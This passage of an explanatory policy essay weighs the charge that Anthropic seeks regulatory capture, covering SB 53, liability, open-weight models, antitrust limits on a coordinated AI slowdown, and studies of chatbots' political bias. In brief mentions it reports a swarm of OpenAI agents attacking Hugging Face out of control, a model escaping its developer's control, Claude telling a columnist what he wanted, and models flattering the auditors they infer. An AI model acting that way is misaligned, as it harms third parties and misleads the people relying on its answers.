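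| Large aircraft | Government certification of each design | Large, on top of huge development costs |
| New medicines | Proof of safety and effectiveness before sale | Large, because approval takes years |

Kahn quoted a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Russell has a fair point about priorities, since a bad sandwich can't do much damage. But restaurant inspectors know what to look for, while AI evaluators are still working out how to test for loss of control. Anthropic's framework is closest to car regulation, where the government mostly steps in after a manufacturer has broken a rule or sold something dangerous.

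The best example in Sacks's favor is drug regulation. In his June essay, Amodei complained that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that a wave of drugs discovered by AI would overwhelm the system. He wanted faster regulation for medicine and stricter regulation for AI, arguing that their dangers differ, but that difference wouldn't prevent delays. If AI companies release better models every few months, their regulator could also receive more applications than it can handle.

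Amodei also wrote that rigid safety requirements tend to go wrong. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policies, he thought it very likely that 95% of a company's compliance work would go to requirements that turn out to matter little, while the requirements would miss some of the biggest risks. He gave this as the reason Anthropic had asked only for transparency in earlier years. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to write better rules, which is plausible for hacking but much less certain for loss of control.

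The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic medicine could pass. That would be a good example of capture, but American law gives generics a shorter route by not requiring their makers to repeat the original trials, and generics now fill about nine in ten prescriptions. An approval system can therefore let cheap competitors in if legislators design it that way. Anthropic's proposal for easier tests for models behind the frontier follows a similar principle.

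A power to block models still fits the charge of regulatory capture better than SB 53 does, since a company with influence over the tests or the agency could use them to stop a rival's product. The framework's revenue and spending thresholds protect most startups from this, so Anthropic's large competitors would have more reason to worry. Anthropic would be taking a risk too. The government had restricted Anthropic's newest models within days of their release in June 2026, and a permanent power would let it do the same to any later model.

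### Liability instead of approval

Sacks's alternative is product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by their defective products. In September he told AI companies to stop demanding an approval process that would replace it, according to Constantin. The advantages of liability are that nobody has to wait for permission, a startup pays nothing unless it causes harm, and a company that knows its own model well can choose the cheapest way to make it safe.

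The columnist Erick Erickson developed this into an argument about competition. In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he argued that audits are a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, while liability grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. He added that he had asked Claude to draw the material together, and that it had written almost all of the column and concluded that Anthropic was running a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's agreement is poor evidence, because a chatbot will often build the case its user seems to want.

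Liability is poorly suited to the disasters that worry Anthropic. A startup with $20 million in assets can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harm on that scale. If a hacker causes the damage with a model that several companies have modified, the victims may be unable to show which company was at fault. If AI killed everybody, as some researchers fear, no one could sue. Liability can also favour big companies, which can more easily insure themselves and survive years of litigation.

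A country can use liability and safety rules together, as the United States does for cars. The European Union also combines them, although Constantin describes it as having made the same choice as Sacks. From 9 December 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove the company was careless, but it also regulates AI models directly through its AI Act.

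Sacks's fear that approval would replace liability has some basis. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many injury claims under state law. Anthropic's framework, however, recommends that complying with the federal rules should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour when someone sues under state law. Erickson complained that Amodei had not addressed product liability in his September essay, but Anthropic had already taken a position on it in June, against its own commercial interest. In the 2024 debate over SB 1047, Anthropic had even preferred liability to detailed safety rules, a position close to what Sacks recommends now.

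### Open-weight models

Rules on open-weight models could reduce competition more than any paperwork requirement, because these models give startups an alternative to buying from Anthropic or OpenAI. A Department of Justice summary of a discussion with Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang covers their importance to startups and the platforms that use them to help new companies enter the market. A ban would exclude competitors directly, but a rule that doesn't mention open weights could have the same effect if it required something their developers can't do, such as switching a model off after thousands of people have downloaded it.

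In the July 2026 podcast, Sacks argued that treating Chinese models as products of theft would wreck American open-source work, because so much of it builds on them. His example was the coding company Cursor, which had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If American law treated Kimi K2.5 as stolen property, Cursor's version might be illegal too, even though Cursor had stolen nothing.

The theft in this dispute is mainly distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a model such as Claude and trains its own model to imitate the replies. This can give the new model some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is common and often harmless, since companies regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It is harder to say whether it is theft when a competitor does it without permission, because the competitor copies the model's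 behaviour but never obtains its weights.

Anthropic asks for less in its framework than Sacks feared. The framework would require large developers to watch for unauthorised distillation, and would set up channels for them to report attacks and share defences with the government and one another. Anthropic justifies this on security grounds, arguing that a model that is safe to release stops being safe if someone can steal or quietly copy it. A copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason, since distillation lets rivals benefit from research it paid for.

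This proposal would not make it illegal for an American startup to use a Chinese model. The government would have to ban that separately, and Sacks was right that a ban would hurt companies such as Cursor. Shared reporting could cause a smaller problem if one laboratory wrongly accused a startup of distillation and warned the others, because the startup might then lose access to all the leading models at once.

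Amodei's August post went further than the framework's section on distillation. He supported government tests for open-weight models once they approach the frontier, and wrote that the rules should leave room for such models while addressing their particular risks. The main risk is that nobody can recall published weights. If a closed model turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer can block those requests or withdraw the model, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it and train away its safeguards.

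That is a good reason to test open-weight models before release, but it also means that identical rules would burden them more than closed models. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would judge the risk of a model with its safeguards in place. A closed model could pass because of filters that an open-weight version could not rely on. The framework covers only developers with very large revenues or research budgets, so a startup that adapts a downloaded model would be exempt. Startups would still be affected if the rules stopped Meta from publishing a model they would otherwise have adapted.

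Amodei doubts that open weights do much to spread power, because people still need chips to run the models. He is probably right about who would control the most powerful AI. His argument is less convincing when applied to ordinary competition, since a startup can rent chips from many suppliers but can get Claude only on Anthropic's terms.

Sacks's charge therefore fits open-weight models better than SB 53, which doesn't forbid anyone to publish weights. A rule that kept these models off the market would benefit Anthropic, whatever its motive. So far, though, Anthropic has asked for tests of models near the frontier and for reports of copying, and most of the harm Sacks described would come from a much broader policy.

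### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and he thought a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage.

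Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needed the government's help because competitors who discuss how fast to develop their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

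Sacks answered within about a day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also questioned whether METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was independent of Anthropic.

Sacks advised the companies to "agree" to stop, which may be exactly the sort of deal antitrust law forbids. The law has little bearing on a company that decides by itself to stop. Sacks presumably meant that each company should make its own decision, but Amodei's request for a waiver was about the difference between separate decisions and an agreement.

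### Why companies don't want to slow down alone

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or keep racing. The invented scores below combine profit with the value of avoiding a disaster, and higher is better.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

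If B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both slowed down. Neither can rely on the other's promise, so they need a way to check that both have slowed down.

There is some evidence that AI companies are in this position. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that none could be confident the others would follow. He quotes Anthropic's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way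 to decide what to do next.

But companies can slow down alone for a while. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and, according to Kahn, kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. Anthropic delayed a training run later in the year. So Sacks was right that nothing stops a worried company from acting, at least briefly. He had less to say about the long slowdown Amodei wanted, which would give safety research an extra year or two. A company that slowed down for that long could lose its place in the market if its rivals kept going.

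The same table could describe two companies fixing their prices. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but both would do better if they agreed to keep prices high. Price fixing is wrong because it makes customers pay more. A slowdown would also hurt customers, by making them wait longer for better models, but they and everybody else might gain from a lower risk of disaster. Whether Amodei's plan would serve the public or act as a cartel depends largely on how big that risk is.

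### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the justification, and Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. Competitors who agree to stop developing or releasing products appear to be limiting output.

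Safety may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good and an industry can't exempt itself by arguing otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. But no sensible company would want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test this.

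He also works through a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
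| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still limits what the others produce |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High, and courts might condemn it automatically |
| Congress requires pauses by law | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. This supports Amodei's claim that the companies have a real legal problem. But he understated the problem, because a waiver for "conversations" would not protect a deal that limited how fast the companies could develop AI.

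### The lawsuit and the reaction in Washington

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs wanted to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argued that the companies had made an illegal deal in public when Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They said a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

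The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case may be the claim that the companies made a deal. Agreeing with an essay is not obviously a commitment to do anything, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought the important discussions had not yet happened. Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work" helps the plaintiffs slightly more, but he was talking about giving people confidence in safety, which a company can do without limiting its output. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also accepted that AI "could kill us all", and said this was more likely if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements.

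Officials were hostile to the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That request goes much further than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations, and it fits Sacks's complaint better.

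Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, but his reason contradicts Sacks's. Sacks thinks such rules would protect Anthropic from competition, while Trump asked why the companies wanted rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both could be right only about different rules, since strict ones might ruin the companies and weak ones might protect them.

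Some critics of big business sided with Sacks on this point. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself while Amodei's company was in the lead. His objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because the leader has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

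In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety agreements between AI companies needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the companies had shown that their incentives don't favour safety, and preferred that the government regulate them in advance.

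In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can probably share research on safety tests without much legal trouble, so Sacks was largely right that they didn't need a waiver to start working together. The expert advice helps less with an agreement to slow down, because a letter from the Justice Department can't make an illegal agreement legal or stop customers from suing.

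### Who would gain from a slowdown

A slowdown could limit competition far more than SB 53 does, but startups would not necessarily suffer. When a cartel holds back its own products, companies outside it usually benefit because they face less competition. Amodei argued similarly in August that the slowdown Anthropic prefers would slow the very best models and leave everyone else free to catch up. He wrote that this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including developers of open-weight models.

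A rule that slows AI development could erase Anthropic's lead or prolong it, depending on which companies it slows. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and both normally improve at the same speed. If a rule halves only Anthropic's speed, the rival catches up in a year. If it halves both companies' speed, the rival needs a year instead of six months to reach the point where Anthropic started.

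Amodei's September essay leaves some doubt about which he wants. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This could mean that no company would lose out by being more careful than the others. But a company that is ahead keeps its advantage only if its rivals slow down too. A deal like that would fit the charge of serving Anthropic at its competitors' expense much better than SB 53 does.

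In November, Amodei moved towards legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which included speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for a federal law. Felstead had called a legal requirement the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and Congress would decide the terms in public. Sacks could again object to such a regulation, and the first thing to check in any bill would be whether the speed limit applies to companies that trail Anthropic.

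## "Woke AI" and the charge of political hostility

Sacks's post about a plan to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic-led states added politics to what had been mostly an argument about competition. Anthropic's critics have used the word "woke" for three different complaints:

- Claude's answers lean left.
- Anthropic supports laws that would force a left-wing lean on everybody's AI.
- Anthropic's leaders and staff are partisans who oppose Trump.

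Any of these complaints could be true without the others. A company of committed Democrats could build a neutral chatbot, for example. Only the complaint about laws has much to do with regulatory capture.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* gave "woke AI" an official meaning on 23 July 2025, three months before Sacks's post (Federal Register, 2025). Trump wrote that ideological bias makes AI less accurate, and he called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies. He gave three examples without naming the companies. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures, which matches a 2024 episode with Google's Gemini. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The third told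 a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order doesn't cover models sold to private customers, which Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate.

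The word "intentionally" matters because a model can pick up a political lean from its training text without anybody at the company wanting it to. Such a model would fall short of neutrality, but its developer would not have deliberately built an ideology into it. Trump was less careful when he signed the order. He said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

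In a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the two principles. Companies that want federal contracts now have to measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Anthropic, like its competitors, therefore has a commercial reason to produce good bias scores.

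### How researchers measure political bias

A chatbot asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty could show a left-wing bias by giving only the arguments for abolition. It could also give both sides and then recommend abolition, or write a better essay for an abolitionist than for a supporter of the death penalty. A test that detects one of these faults can easily miss another.

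The easiest way to measure a model's political bias is to give it a political questionnaire with fixed answers, and most leading models score left of centre. But people rarely use chatbots that way, and the results may partly reflect models' tendency to please the tester. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) argues that models adapt their answers to the sort of person they infer is testing them. Other researchers analyse longer answers, ask members of the public to rate them, or compare how a model treats matching requests from the left and the right.

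None of these methods can establish what a neutral answer would be. On the death penalty, people can agree about the facts and still disagree about which values matter most. On other subjects, the evidence clearly favours one party's position, and a model that gave both parties' positions equal weight would be balanced but inaccurate. Trump's order calls for both truth and neutrality but gives developers no guidance for when they conflict.

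### The two studies Amodei cited

In his October 2025 statement, Amodei rejected the claim that Anthropic's models are "uniquely politically biased" and cited two studies. One was *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), which the conservative Manhattan Institute published in January 2025. Rozado compared 20 chatbot models in four ways:

1. He counted how often each model used 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress (such as "gun violence") and 1,000 typical of Republicans (such as "illegal immigrants").
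2. He had another AI model judge whether each chatbot's policy recommendations were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. There were 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics.
3. He had the same judge rate how warmly each chatbot wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
4. He gave each chatbot three political questionnaires, ten times each.

Rozado checked the phrase-counting method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and its results correlated strongly (0.80) with an independent rating of the outlets' politics. He then converted each method's results into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is from the average, and averaged each model's four scores. The combined score therefore ranks the models against one another.

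Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's main model, came sixth from the least biased. Amodei said it was less biased than models from most of the other major providers, which is true if each company's best-known large model stands for the company:

| Company | Model | Rank out of 20, least biased first |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok Beta | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 14 |
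| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 17 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19 |

The comparison looks worse for Anthropic if each company is represented by its least biased model. Google, xAI, Mistral, Meta and Hugging Face each had a model that ranked as less biased than Claude, though most of these were small models that few people used as their everyday chatbot. Google's models ranked both first and last. Amodei's summary was fair, but he left out that Rozado found a "moderate left-leaning tilt" even in the top six.

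His other source was a May 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, usually called the Stanford study. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked about 10,000 Americans to compare the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers. They saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. On average, people could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral.

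Perceived bias varied widely between models. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, people saw OpenAI's o3 as favouring the Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on the other three. They saw Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as neutral on 21 topics and as slightly favouring the Democrats on six and the Republicans on three.

Amodei wrote that this study gave "no reason to single out Anthropic", because people rated many other companies' models as more biased. He was right about that, since OpenAI and xAI were rated the most biased and Anthropic could have ranked no higher than third of eight. But Republicans saw a left-wing slant in all eight companies' models, including Anthropic's. Both studies support his claim that Claude is not unusual, but neither shows that it is neutral. He didn't say it was, and he admitted that no model is balanced in every reply.

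### Anthropic's own test

Three weeks later, Anthropic published a new test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Its researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair sought the same kind of help from opposite political positions. One might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' health care policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republicans'. A model would lose marks if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

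| Model | Even-handed pairs | Responses that acknowledged the other side | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic did not win its own test, which makes it less likely that the company rigged the test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and a model with a political blind spot may well miss the same fault in its own answers.

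To check for this, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request. The check shows that the scores didn't depend much on which AI model graded them, but it can't rule out a bias that Claude and GPT-5 share, and most studies find that both lean left.

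Hall made this objection in *AI's Political Architecture*, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had released studies that relied on their own models as judges. His team had found that AI models often disagree with ordinary Americans about which answers are slanted. He also thought that the public would not trust companies to mark their own work, whatever the method: "We don't let students grade their own exams." (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, whose model came last in Anthropic's test, though he says the work is unrelated to his research.)

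The test's set-up may also have helped Claude. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its consumer app, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any such instructions. It had recently updated Claude's instructions to ask for political balance, and acknowledged that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to use them. The 94% is therefore a decent measure of how equally Claude's app helped the two sides, but is little evidence of which side Claude would choose if asked to pick one.

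### Independent tests in 2026

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put the Stanford questions to six newer models. A reporter recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both, as Schaul (2026) explained in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Claude was in the middle, according to the figures in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*:

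| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Claude gave both sides in the other 57% of its answers. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as a model with conservative principles, still leaned left more often than Claude did.

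However, the *Post* told the models to answer in 30 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a second opinion. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions one at a time:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
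| The *Post*'s instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, an idea few Republicans support. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it makes every model look more balanced. With those questions excluded, the article's author had AI models grade the overall lean of the answers. They judged 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed, 15.8% centre-left and none solidly left. One of the graders was Anthropic's Fable 5, though the author had the graders check one another and reviewed some scores by hand.

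Claude also leans left in role-play. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models act out 20 political dilemmas, such as a dispute over a union at work, under increasing pressure to take a side. AI judges scored them from -100 (right) to +100 (left). Claude scored 24.8, less than any other American model except Grok, whose score of -7.8 was too variable to distinguish from zero. GPT scored 29.1 and Llama 38.6. But the judges also gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5, so the scale's true centre is probably above zero, and Claude's lean may be only about nine points.

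*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used contrasting pairs of political prompts, somewhat as Anthropic had, but its results were less flattering to Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% for being consistently helpful, behind GPT-5.5 (76.3%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.8%) and Grok 4.3 (71.5%). It did better on consistency of tone, and its overall average of 51.8% was ahead of Grok's. These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's 94% because the two tests define success differently, so a company's reputation for fairness can depend on who designs the test.

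*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models mention first and discuss at greatest length. It placed even Grok on the left by November 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened with the economically left-wing side 59.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-4o and 52.3% for Grok 4.

Together, these studies suggest that Claude leans moderately left, usually less than ChatGPT and about as much as a typical chatbot. Critics who call Claude "woke" are right if they mean that it leans somewhat left, but the same is true of nearly every competitor.

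It's much harder to show that Anthropic wanted this. Since early 2024 the company has trained Claude on written descriptions of the character it should have. In one, Claude says it tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it aims to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones. Rozado found only a mild lean in models that had learned from internet text but not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. That training may strengthen the lean without anyone intending it, for example if the people who rate answers share similar politics. The LessWrong article gives a similar explanation, that developers in the San Francisco Bay Area may not notice a slant that other Americans would.

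The strongest hint of deliberate steering in these studies concerns Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, has long called Claude "woke AI". In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave left-leaning answers on many subjects but took an entirely right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public views. The Decoder thought this suggested that someone had intervened. Trump's order treats a lean added on purpose as worse than one that comes from the training data.

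### Whether Anthropic backs "woke" laws

Sacks's own accusation was about legislation. The only state AI law that Anthropic was prominently supporting at the time was SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks and does not limit how conservative a company can make its chatbot. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

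The closest SB 53 comes to a progressive aim is its plan for a public computing cluster, meant to support "equitable" AI among other goals. The plan imposes no duty on developers and does not affect their models' output. Sacks wrote "Woke AI and other AI regulations", so he may have counted SB 53 among the other regulations. That reading would make his sentence more accurate but leave him with no example of a "woke" law that Anthropic supported.

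State laws against algorithmic discrimination fit his description better. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, did not unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. It covered unequal results as well as unequal treatment. Suppose a hiring program recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths that federal guidelines have long treated as a warning sign. The company might have to change the program even if the program never used applicants' sex as an input.

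Trump objected to this in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that Colorado's law could force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. This concern is serious because if a program's predictions are accurate and the groups really differ in, for example, relevant experience, making the results more equal could make the predictions less accurate. But a program that has learned from a company's past discrimination may be inaccurate as well as unfair, and then correcting it improves both. In either case, the law was about decisions on jobs and loans and had little to do with a chatbot's opinions. It even exempted many chatbots if their terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content, a condition that was about the closest the law came to requiring the political control of speech that "woke AI" suggests.

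Sacks gave no evidence in his post that Anthropic had supported Colorado's law or others like it. But the company has left room for such laws by opposing the moratorium and drafting a federal bill that would let states keep regulating how businesses use AI.

Unlike SB 53, Trump's order on "woke AI" is a government rule about the politics of chatbots' answers. Its reach is narrower than a state law's, since a company can avoid it by not selling to the federal government. But it still gives officials financial leverage over how companies train their models, which should also worry anyone who fears that states will use AI rules to promote an ideology.

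### The evidence that Anthropic is partisan

Sacks had better evidence for his complaint about the people who run Anthropic. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) describes a since-deleted Facebook post from the 2024 campaign in which Amodei reportedly called Trump a "feudal warlord" and urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris. It also notes that his sister and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, donated to Harris's campaign and, early in her career, worked for Hillary Clinton.

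Anthropic also hired at least three prominent AI officials from the Biden administration:

- Ben Buchanan helped design Biden's "diffusion rule", a system of controls on chip exports that Trump later scrapped.
- Elizabeth Kelly led the government's AI Safety Institute.
- Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council.

In March 2025 Anthropic stopped using two law firms, Skadden and Latham & Watkins, after they settled with Trump. Amodei reportedly told staff that he would not work with firms that gave in to what he saw as an attack on the rule of law. The company's public arguments against the moratorium and against selling advanced chips to China added to Sacks's view that it was politically hostile. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Sacks also noticed that Amodei had gone to the World Economic Forum in Davos instead of Trump's inauguration, and officials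 close to Sacks looked into whether Claude was "woke".

This is good evidence that Anthropic's founders lean towards the Democrats and that Amodei disliked Trump, but weaker evidence about the company's policies. Many Republicans also opposed the moratorium that the articles argued against. Amodei pointed out in his statement that his opposition to chip sales put him alongside Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, two of the Senate's most conservative members. Companies often hire officials from an outgoing administration because they know the subject and need jobs.

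In his reply, Amodei listed the ways Anthropic worked with the Trump administration. Besides its Defense Department agreement, the company had offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1. Government users had access to Claude on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, supported his efforts to expand energy supply, and joined a White House pledge on health care. Amodei wrote that the company had hired Republicans as well as Democrats and that former Trump officials sat on one of its advisory councils.

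Kahn names several of the Republicans, including Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House; the former Missouri senator Roy Blunt, who advises the company on national security; and Anthony Cimino, who had worked for House Republicans and now runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Some of these appointments were part of an effort to mend relations, and Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm well connected to Trump, only after its fight with the Pentagon. These hires show that the company was willing to deal with Republicans, at least when it needed them, but not what its founders believe.

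A partisan motive would fit poorly with the commercial motive Sacks alleged in his first post. Other technology companies protected their business by flattering Trump and hiring his allies. Kahn describes Anthropic's refusal to do this as a deliberate choice that damaged its position in Washington, though it appealed to employees and some customers.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei's meetings in Washington in December 2025 seemed to go fairly well. Jones reported that Anthropic's spokesperson called them "productive and substantive" and stressed the shared goal of winning the AI race. Within weeks, however, the company was in a much more damaging dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

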